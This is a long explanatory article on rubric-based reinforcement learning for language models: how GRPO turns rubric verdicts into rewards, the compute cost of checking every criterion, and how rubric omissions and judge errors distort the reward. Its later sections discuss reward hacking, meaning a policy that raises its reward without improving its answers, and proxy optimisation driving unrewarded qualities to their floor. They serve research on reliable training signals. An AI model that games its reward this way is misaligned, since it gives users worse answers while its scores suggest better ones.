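# The cost of checking every rubric criterion in reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks

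## How a written answer is scored against a rubric during training

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a method of training language models on tasks with no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a biography. During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt. A second model scores every answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to that prompt should contain or avoid. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring answers this way has two persistent problems. Checking every item on every answer takes a lot of compute, and no rubric covers everything that matters.

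### The training loop

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters determine the probability of each possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those parameters by trial and error. The model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it writes to a prompt is called a sample. A scoring procedure gives each sample a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the parameters to make samples with higher rewards more probable and those with lower rewards less probable. The updated policy then answers the next prompt.

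Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this method with fine-tuning on example answers, which trains a model to predict the next token of a supplied text. Reinforcement learning works on whole responses and indicates only which are better and which are worse. Because the policy learns only through the reward, it can pick up the reward's flaws.

In mathematics and programming, the reward is easy to compute and reliable. A script compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the program against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes many recent gains in language models to this kind of training, because a fixed rule is hard to exploit. But it only works for tasks whose outcome a machine can check with such a rule. If a parent writes that their baby has a fever, a script can't score the reply by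 comparing it with an answer key, because two good replies might not share a sentence.

For such tasks, developers have usually relied on a reward model, which learns from human preferences to give an answer one overall score, or have asked an existing language model to rate the answer directly, say from 1 to 10. Preference data is expensive to collect, as Wolfe notes, and a single score doesn't show which qualities it was based on. Language models used as raters also tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers they generated themselves. A rubric divides the assessment of an answer into many smaller questions.

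### Criteria, weights and verdicts

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can check independently and reproducibly. In the finest-grained rubrics, which the survey calls atomic, an answer either satisfies each criterion or does not. The standard reward assumes atomic criteria.

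Each criterion usually has a weight, a number that expresses its importance. A verifier checks whether a sample meets a criterion. The verifier is sometimes an ordinary program. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), which deals with instruction following, uses a rule to check "hard" constraints and a language model to check "soft" ones. A rule suits a 200-word limit but not a requirement to sound sympathetic. A verifier that is a language model is called a judge, and judges do most of the checking on open-ended tasks.

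Suppose a rubric has k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ, and the verifier returns verdicts v₁ to vₖ, each 1 if the sample meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so prompts with seven and twenty criteria are scored on the same scale. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the special case where the rubric has only one criterion.

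Some rubrics also list faults, which have negative weights, so the formula needs adjusting. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, adds up the weights of all the criteria that hold, including faults, and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives an answer credit for each fault it avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. The two rules can give the same answer different scores. If a rubric has positive criteria worth 10 points in total and one fault worth −2, an empty answer, which meets no positive criteria and commits no fault, scores 0 under the HealthBench rule and 2/12, or 0.17, under the other.

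Scoring an answer against a rubric requires a weight for each criterion and a way to combine the verdicts into a single reward, called aggregation. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats these as separate choices. The rubric's designers may set the weights, or an algorithm may learn them from preference data or adapt them during training, and any of these options can be used with any aggregation method. The weighted sum is still the default aggregation method.

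### A worked example

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself. On an easy prompt it is a poor result and on a hard one a good result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the experiments on rubric rewards, deals with this by comparing samples of the same prompt with each other. GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the rule. The policy writes a group of samples, and each sample has an advantage:

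A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its estimate of the expected reward, whereas other algorithms use a second network, typically about as large as the policy. The update multiplies each advantage by the sample's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far one batch can move the policy, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.

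For example, a prompt might ask for a short biography of Marie Curie, with a rubric of five criteria whose weights add up to 10. The policy writes four samples, A to D, and a judge returns twenty verdicts, one per criterion for each sample.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names both Nobel Prizes with field and year | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credits her with discovering polonium and radium | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
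| Gives her birth as Warsaw, 1867 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions her mobile X-ray units in the First World War | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays under 200 words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Advantage** | | +0.97 | +0.65 | 0.00 | −1.62 |

The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.31. The update makes A and B more probable and D much less probable. GRPO rewards a sample for being better than the others, whatever their level. Sample C gets the Nobel Prizes wrong and has an advantage of zero because its reward equals the mean. If A had scored as low as D, the mean would have been 0.5 and the same answer from C would have had an advantage of +0.65.

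All four samples pass the length criterion, so removing it would leave the advantages in the last row of the table unchanged. If the samples tie on every criterion, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Implementations avoid dividing by zero, for instance by setting a small positive minimum for the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does.

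### A high average or every criterion

Sample B scores 0.9 even though it omits the X-ray units. That seems fair for a biography, but it would seem less fair if the missing item were the instruction to call an ambulance. Some tasks require every criterion to hold, which is stricter than a high weighted average. The reward is then the product of the verdicts, which equals their minimum when each verdict is 0 or 1. In the Curie example, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. Sample B, which the weighted average reinforced, now gets the same negative advantage as D.

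*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of instruction following at Meta, gives an example from practice in which a user wants recommendations for hikes in the Ozarks and the rubric has seven criteria. The answer meets six of them but fails the seventh because its headers are bold but not italic and underlined. Its average score is 0.86 with equal weights, and its all-or-nothing reward is 0.

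Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger policy than most public experiments use, was trained with both kinds of reward. Before training, the model met every criterion on 51.4% of the benchmark's prompts, averaged over three categories. The all-or-nothing reward raised this to 58.1%, and a reward equal to the share of criteria met raised it to 53.6%. An even mixture of the two reached a reported 55.7%, but the scores given for its three categories average only 52.8%, so it is uncertain whether the mixture did better than the share-of-criteria reward. The benchmark counts only complete successes, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. Even so, the share-of-criteria reward did eight points better on one category, instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation.

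Requiring an answer to meet every criterion makes success rare. A policy that meets each criterion with probability 0.8, independently of the others, has an expected average score of 0.8 however long the rubric is, but it meets all the criteria only 33% of the time when there are five and 11% when there are ten. Many groups then contain no successes, so their advantages are zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar effect in medical training of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. About two thirds of the groups had identical rewards when a single verdict covered the whole rubric.

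The same paper argues against averaging because a weighted sum lets a policy make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. For example, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same credit as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. The paper proposes ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups, gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and adds up the credit across groups. The expected benefit of meeting one criterion is therefore proportional to the chance that the answer meets the rest of its group. ProRubric did worse than the plain weighted sum on ResearchQA, a science benchmark where breadth is the goal.

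*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but sets the reward to zero if the sample fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. *RLAC* (2025) scores a sample only on its weakest criterion. A critic model picks the criterion the sample seems most likely to fail, and an external verifier checks it.

The number of criteria that must be checked also depends on the type of reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, checking can stop at the first failed criterion because that failure settles the result, but an exact weighted average requires a verdict on every criterion.

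### The Rubrics as Rewards recipe

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method that later work varies or uses as a baseline. The team at Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with a reference answer. A language model, o3-mini or GPT-4o, was then given each prompt and its reference answer and wrote a rubric. The instructions called for 7 to 20 criteria, and the rubrics averaged 7.5. Later work has developed this rubric-writing step much further.

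One example criterion in those instructions requires an answer to name non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan for stones in the ureter. The simplest version of the reward converts each criterion's label into a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for a pitfall. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes, so pitfalls need no negative weights. The policy was the open model Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 16 samples per prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the samples, and GRPO ran for 300 steps on one machine with eight GPUs.

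The team compared two ways of computing a reward from a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge assesses each criterion separately and the weighted-sum formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the prompt, the sample and the whole rubric, balances the criteria itself, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which the code rescales to a 0-to-1 scale.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much a rubric's origin matters in a separate experiment on HealthBench data. They used implicit aggregation for all the rubric rewards.

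| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from human experts | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written with no expert knowledge beyond the model's own raises the score by eight points over a plain rating. Writing the rubric with the reference answer in view adds another four. The paper describes even its weakest rubric reward as significantly better than comparison with a reference answer, but the difference between 32.0 and 31.7, reported without error bars, is too small to support that. The 1.1-point gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is also too small to rank them, and the paper calls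 the two comparable. Caution applies to every row because HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so a policy trained on rubrics is tested in a familiar format.

A fixed list of four criteria for all prompts did much worse. It required an answer to be correct, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise, and be helpful in practice. In the main medical experiment, this list with explicit aggregation scored 24.7%, no better than the 24.9% of a plain rating. In a further HealthBench test with implicit aggregation, it scored 29.0%, against 37.2% for full rubrics specific to each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the difference to missing context, and the wording of the list supports this explanation. Unlike the criterion about CT scans, a criterion that only requires correct information doesn't specify which information is correct for the question, so the judge has to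 work that out unaided, as it would for a plain rating. GRPO probably adds a second effect. A judge with no further guidance will often find all sixteen fluent answers to a question correct and helpful, and criteria on which the samples tie contribute nothing to the advantages.

Other parts of the rubric mattered less. In the same test, rubrics with only the essential criteria reached 35.6%, rubrics without weights 37.6% and rubrics without pitfalls 38.4%. Careful weighting seems to make little difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that reweighting the criteria under explicit aggregation barely changed its results. Rubrics also made a weak judge more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy Gunjal and colleagues trained scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the figures were 27.9% and 25.3%.

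Implicit aggregation scored higher than explicit aggregation on medical prompts, with 31.9% against 29.8% when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and 31.1% against 25.6% when o3-mini did. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's ability to balance the criteria differently for each prompt, which hand-set weights don't allow. The implicit form also scored higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark, but those results are noisy. The best implicit policy reached 38.6%, with a standard deviation of four points between runs, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 36.0% without rubric training. In the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, the largest relative gains over plain ratings are 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

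Later comparisons support the implicit form only in part. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the criteria word for word and changed only the aggregation. On physician-written criteria held out from training, the Qwen3-4B policy scored 26.0 with explicit aggregation and 36.7 with implicit, though it had scored 54.1 before training. In science, switching to implicit aggregation recovered little of the performance lost in training. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, which uses a 31-billion-parameter policy, explicit aggregation leads on raw HealthBench scores, but implicit aggregation leads once the scores are adjusted for answer length.

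A theoretical argument also supports separate verdicts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) considers how much a judge's choice between two samples reveals about their difference on one criterion. If the judge looks at that criterion alone, the difference drives the choice directly. If it weighs K criteria at once, the difference counts only for its share of the total, and the other criteria can reinforce it, cancel it or reverse it. With equal weights, the information that one comparison gives about the criterion shrinks by a factor of the order of K², or about 25 for the Curie rubric. The calculation is informal, and it leaves out that one overall verdict gives a little information about all K criteria at the same time. With 16 samples and 7.5 criteria, overall verdicts (implicit aggregation) also take far fewer judgements per prompt, 16 compared with about 120 for separate verdicts (explicit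 aggregation).

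## What it costs to check every criterion on every sample

Exhaustive verification means checking every listed criterion on every sample. The usual argument against it, which *RLAC* makes in its strongest form, is that it costs too much. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A good answer to an open-ended prompt must meet many criteria.
2. A verdict on one sample doesn't carry over to the next, so each new sample needs a fresh set.
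3. Each verdict costs money, time or the use of a tool.
4. Training repeats all of this for every sample the policy writes.

The premises are each roughly true, but the total cost they imply varies by a factor of thousands across tasks, and the argument is weaker than it sounds for short text answers.

### How many criteria an answer has to meet

Published rubrics are long. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries using HealthBench rubrics. Those rubrics held 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per answer and a range from 2 to 48. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. Several training experiments use RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* counts 12,956 criteria over 500 prompts, or about 26 each.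 *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, has far longer rubrics. It divides 20 replications into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, about 416 per paper.

A good answer may not need to meet so many criteria. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub prompt about which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes. The answer is beriberi, and the rubric has 23 criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored less than two points lower on HealthBench when they trained it on the essential criteria alone. So part of the count reflects the habits of the person or model that wrote the rubric, and a developer who finds 26 criteria too expensive could start by asking for fewer.

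On other tasks, the number of criteria is harder to cut. A replication of a research paper has hundreds of parts that can fail separately. In *ClinConsensus*, about 42% of the criteria apply to only one case, and many of these specify a particular drug and dose or a laboratory threshold. A short generic list can't replace them, which is also why the four-item list in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments did so badly.

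### What carries over between samples

Each verdict applies to only one combination of prompt, sample and criterion. Even if sample A in the Curie example mentions the X-ray units, a judge still has to read sample B to check whether it does too. After each update, the policy generates different text, which needs its own verdicts.

Calls to the judge can share some work through prefix caching, in which the software serving a language model stores its processed form of the start of a request and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. The standard HealthBench grading template, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints, makes one call per criterion and puts the conversation before the criterion, so all the calls for one answer begin with the same text. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that a fixed set of principles for all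 prompts benefits fully from caching, while rubrics written for each prompt add text that the cache can't cover, but this is too pessimistic for layouts like HealthBench's. The discount can be large. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) lists a price of $3 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million tokens read from the cache. Caching only makes reading the input cheaper, though, and the judge still has to generate every verdict.

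For factual tasks, evidence can also be reused. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, look facts up before training begins. The untrained model answers each prompt eight times, and they extract the claims from its answers, check them against Wikipedia, and keep the supported ones as a checklist. During training, a model compares each new sample with the checklist instead of searching for evidence. They say that looking up every claim afresh is too inefficient for large training runs. The second premise still holds in a narrower form, since each sample needs its own comparison. The checklist also can't be used to score claims outside it, so Li and colleagues had to train a separate model for those.

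### What a single verdict costs

Some criteria take almost no compute to check, such as a word limit, which a script can verify. When the verifier is a judge model, the compute depends mostly on how much text the judge has to read.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 500 answers on 3,766 criteria for about $2.43, or half a cent per answer and less than a tenth of a cent per verdict. Starace and colleagues paid about $66 to grade one PaperBench submission with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI. Their judge assesses each criterion separately, and each time it receives the paper, the full rubric and up to ten files of the submission. This adds up to some 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 tokens and 16 cents per verdict, about 250 times the GPT-4o cost per verdict.

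PaperBench requires GPU time as well as fees. Many of its criteria concern results, so before grading, the team ran each submission on a fresh virtual machine with its own GPU. They allowed up to 12 hours, although the average script finished in five and a half minutes. A reduced version of the benchmark skips this step and grades only the code, for about $10 per submission. For OpenAI's o1, the one model the team compared on both versions, the scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so grading the code alone is a poor substitute for running it.

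Delay is a separate problem from price. GRPO can't compute an advantage until every sample in the group has a reward, so one slow request holds up the rest. Rezaei and colleagues list grading latency, rate limits and failed calls as causes of stalled updates. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also names latency and limits on concurrent requests as reasons computing rewards takes a substantial share of training time. Running judge calls concurrently or starting them earlier can reduce the delay a lot. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, makes four times as many judge calls as its baseline, but training took only 78% longer, mainly because the calls ran concurrently. *SeekJudge* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer, lets the judge start while the agent is still acting. This cut the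 overhead, most of it waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. Neither technique reduces the number of calls, so the fees stay the same.

Someone also has to write the criteria, and each PaperBench rubric took several weeks of work with one of the original paper's authors. Grading a single submission by hand took an expert tens of hours. Unlike the other work, writing doesn't have to be repeated for each training sample, because one rubric serves every sample of its prompt. For the coding tasks in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, a model-written rubric cost a median of $1.16, or about $0.25 with prompt caching.

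### FActScore: a long list that ends

Factual biographies show what exhaustive verification involves when someone actually carries it out. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies of people with a Wikipedia page and measured what share of each biography Wikipedia supports. Their automated procedure has three steps:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information.
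2. For each fact, a search component retrieves relevant passages from Wikipedia.
3. A language model receives the passages and the fact, and judges whether the fact is true or false.

The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie includes the sentence "She won the Nobel Prizes in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1910." The first step might split this into four facts: the physics prize, its year, the chemistry prize and its year. The first three are supported, but she won the chemistry prize in 1911, so the sentence scores 0.75. Splitting matters because if whole sentences were checked, this one would have to be marked wrong. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

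The criteria here come from the sample rather than a rubric, so two biographies of the same person have different criteria, and a longer biography has more of them. Biographies averaged 26 facts for InstructGPT, 35 for ChatGPT and 41 for PerplexityAI, and GPT-4 averaged 61 in a later comparison. A GRPO group of sixteen ChatGPT-length biographies would need about 555 verdicts, each with its own retrieval. Human checkers cost $4 per biography. The best automated variant for each model came within two percentage points of the human score on average, although Min and colleagues warn that automated checking is less reliable on individual facts.

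The procedure assumes that there is no debate about whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that all facts count equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions suit biographies better than most tasks. The procedure also measures only precision, so a biography consisting of one correct sentence gets a perfect score.

Later versions of the procedure search the web instead of Wikipedia. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a typical answer of 14 sentences, one such tool, VeriScore, makes 14 calls to extract claims, 23 Google searches and 23 calls to verify the claims. This takes about 100 seconds. At that rate, checking the 2,048 samples in a realistic update would take 57 hours if the tool handled them one at a time. In practice, the checks would run in parallel. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rebuilt VeriScore for training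 by putting all extraction requests in one batch, running searches at the same time and using several copies of the model. This cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

So this kind of task is expensive, but a large enough budget settles it. Every claim in a biography can get its verdict.

### Program edge cases: a list that doesn't end

A larger budget would not make it possible to check every criterion for a program. A function that sorts any list of numbers should handle an empty list, a list with one element, repeated values, negative values, a list that is already in order, and so on without limit. It may pass a thousand tests and fail on the next input. A formal proof can sometimes cover every input of one particular program, but no general method can decide correctness for all programs. *RLAC* uses biographies and programs as its two test cases because a biography's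 list of criteria is finite but expensive to check, while a program's list can never be completed.

The two cases call for different remedies, but people who argue from cost tend to conflate them. Cheaper verdicts make exhaustive verification feasible if the list of criteria is finite. Otherwise, more money buys more tests, but "checking every criterion" can only mean checking those that someone thought to write down. Medical advice falls in between. A physician can list most of what a good reply should contain, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is much harder to list all the ways a reply can mislead. The length of such a rubric, whether 12 or 26 criteria, depends on where its writer stopped.

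### Multiplying by the number of samples

The fourth premise is simple arithmetic. For a training run with a fixed rubric for each prompt,

checks = epochs × prompts × samples per prompt × criteria × judges

An epoch is one pass through all the training prompts. The number of criteria is the average per prompt. The last factor is 1 unless several judges assess each criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues ran GRPO on RubricHub as a baseline for their own method, which trains without a judge. They trained for 5 epochs with 16 samples per prompt, so each prompt produced 80 samples to grade. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, returned its verdicts on a whole rubric in one call, so the number of criteria didn't affect the number of calls.

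| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 12,519 | 19,806 |
| Whole-rubric calls per prompt | 80 | 80 |
| Whole-rubric calls in total | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Separate checks at 26 criteria per prompt (illustration) | 26 million | 41 million |

The last row is a hypothetical calculation. It combines the call counts with the average of 26 criteria per prompt from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and assumes that medical and science rubrics are equally long. Each update used 128 prompts and required the judge to grade 2,048 samples. Checking each criterion separately would take about 53,000 verdicts per update, or about 26 million over the medical run's 490 updates. Having three judges vote on each criterion would raise the medical total to about 78 million.

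The formula overstates the number of checks when an all-or-nothing reward lets the judge stop at the first failure. If a sample meets each of 26 criteria with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the judge makes about five checks on average instead of 26. This is slower than running the checks in parallel, since each check has to wait for the one before.

At the GPT-4o rate of half a cent per answer, a million whole-rubric calls would cost around $4,900. Twenty-six million separate verdicts would cost at least $17,000, and probably a good deal more, because every call sends the answer again. GPT-4o-mini would cost less. These sums are tolerable for one run, even in a university, but they add up across a research project. The main comparison by Rezaei and colleagues covers four policies in two domains, which makes eight GRPO runs and about 10 million calls. They cite this expense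 as the reason most of their runs use a single random seed, and they skipped the GRPO baseline for two further model families because of the judge's cost. The expense therefore also weakens the evidence, because small effects are hard to tell from noise with only one run per setting.

### Why benchmarks can afford it

HealthBench and PaperBench check every criterion, but training can't because it has many more samples to grade. To grade its 3,474 search summaries, *Does the Citation Matter?* sent each of the 41,180 criteria to GPT-4.1 as a separate request. A training run on the same prompts, with 5 epochs and 16 samples per prompt, would need 80 times as many requests, or 3.3 million. The study also used a batch service, which charges a lower price but returns results later. That delay is acceptable in an evaluation, but it would leave a policy idle in the middle of training.

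Evaluation can also use a fraction of the prompts. Rezaei and colleagues tested each policy every 50 updates on 300 prompts from each of two benchmarks. Over a medical run, this took about 6,000 calls, well under 1% of the million that training required. The low volume let them use a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the evaluation judge. Another part of the study needed about 32,000 calls per domain, so they used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini there and found that it graded more leniently.

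The contrast is extreme for PaperBench, which tests an agent on 20 papers with three attempts each. Grading all 60 attempts costs about $4,000, so grading a single GRPO update with 2,048 attempts would cost about $135,000. But Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt by o1 costs $400 in fees, six times the price of grading it. A laboratory that could pay for the attempts would probably not be deterred by the cost of grading them.

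### One call for the whole rubric

The RubricHub figures also point to the most obvious objection to the cost argument, which is that 26 million calls are unnecessary if a judge can return all 26 verdicts in one call. Rezaei and colleagues graded this way, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used the same method.

The saving comes from sending the answer only once. Suppose the prompt and answer together take P tokens, each of the K criteria takes c tokens, and the judge writes v tokens per verdict. Then the totals are

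separate calls: K × (P + c + v)

one call: P + K × (c + v)

For an answer with P = 1,000, c + v = 70 and K = 26, separate calls process 27,820 tokens and a single call processes 2,820, about a tenth as many. The saving grows with the length of the answer. *RubricEM* (2026) trains agents that write research reports after many searches, and estimates that joint scoring lowers judge fees by 60 to 70% compared with resending the long record of each agent's work for every criterion. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, where GPT-5.4 grades each candidate in one call, rubrics of twelve or more criteria cost only $0.0012 to $0.0017 more per judgement than shorter ones.

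This objection is largely right for answers that a judge can assess by reading them. But each criterion still adds some cost, because the judge writes a verdict and usually a short reason for it, and output tokens cost four to six times as much as input tokens at the prices these papers list. Each prompt also still requires eighty calls. A judge may be less accurate on 26 criteria at once than on one at a time, which would offset some of the saving.

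The objection is weaker when each criterion needs its own evidence. A single call can't run a program, and it can't look up 23 claims unless the pages have already been fetched. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model that extracts and verifies all the claims in an answer in one pass. This made the whole procedure 6.6 times faster, but the procedure still needs a web search for every sentence.

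### Falling prices

The other objection is that falling prices will solve the problem. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of 26 million verdicts would fall from $17,000 to $1,300 in one year and $100 in two.

The 13-fold estimate is an average over very different cases. The price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the method. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the 13-fold figure on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which measures how well a model grades an answer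 against a rubric. Still, even the low estimates imply a rapid fall, so today's fees for grading short answers are, on their own, a weak reason to reject exhaustive verification.

Checking takes more work when answers contain more claims. GPT-4's biographies contained more than twice as many facts as InstructGPT's. Training can also lengthen answers. In one medical GRPO run by Rezaei and colleagues, the number of checkable claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4, so checking them one by one would have taken 2.4 times as much work at the end as at the start.

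The price estimates also hold performance fixed, and a cheap judge may not be good enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 82.9% of medical criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run, agreed on 92.1%. The gap was wider on PaperBench, where Starace and colleagues compared judges with human graders using the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o-mini cost $8 per submission and scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 for random guessing. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83 for $66, and o1 scored 0.84 for $830. If better policies make subtler mistakes, developers will keep needing judges near the frontier, where prices are highest.

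Some costs of checking don't depend on token prices, such as search fees, GPU time for running submissions and physicians' hours. Cheaper inference also makes the policy's samples cheaper, so the judge's share of the budget may not change.

Agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions before it finishes, raise grading costs the most. *SeekJudge* reports that an agentic judge cost about a hundred times as much as the judge it proposes. Grading a PaperBench submission costs almost 14,000 times as much as grading the half-cent answer. If prices fell 13-fold every year, closing that gap would take nearly four years. At 4.7-fold per year, it would take more than six.

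## How missing criteria and mistaken verdicts distort the reward

Even if every criterion is checked, the reward can be wrong because the rubric omits something that matters or the verifier credits a criterion that the sample doesn't meet. Both faults raise the reward without improving the answer, so they look the same in a training log, but they need different fixes.

Suppose a biography of Marie Curie meets all five criteria of the earlier example and adds that she died in a laboratory explosion. Every verdict is correct, but the biography still scores 1.0 because of an omission in the rubric, which has no criterion covering the false claim. If another biography mentions "two Nobel Prizes" without fields or years and the judge credits the Nobel criterion anyway, that is a verifier error.

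If true quality and reward share a scale from 0 to 1, the total distortion splits into two parts:

measured reward − true quality = (measured reward − reward with perfect verdicts) + (reward with perfect verdicts − true quality)

The first bracket is verifier error and the second is omission. A better judge reduces only the verifier error. Gupta and Joshi (2026) insist on the same separation for rubric rewards in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers.

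### What happens to the qualities nobody rewards

Rewarding only some of what matters can do harm, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it does. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. An optimiser maximises a substitute objective, the proxy, which depends on only some of the attributes, as far as the resources allow.

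Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unrewarded attribute ends at its floor. If an unrewarded attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one. That would raise the proxy further, so the process would not have settled.

The example has four attributes, a to d. Utility is a + b + c + d, the resource limit is a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100, and the proxy rewards only a and b. Suppose all the floors are zero and the process starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. If the optimiser shifts resources evenly from c and d to a and b, utility rises to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1 at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which is worse than the start. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1, so it doesn't show when utility starts to fall.

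A second theorem shows that the harm can be unlimited. It assumes that, for any given level of utility, the feasible states above that level form a closed and bounded set. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that some unrewarded attribute has a low enough minimum.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the result depends heavily on this proviso. In his example, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy rewards only x. Optimising the proxy always ends near (4.25, 0), so utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when the starting point is (3, 3) but rises from 4 to 4.25 when it is (2, 2). He also points out that the theorem's condition excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

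Under Neth's replacement condition, fully optimising the proxy does end in a state worse than the starting state. The condition requires that some unrewarded attribute begin above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. A pretrained language model probably meets this condition, because its answers are already fairly accurate and concise, and few readers would give up all accuracy for more coverage. But both analyses describe only where unlimited optimisation ends, not how much damage a few hundred updates do.

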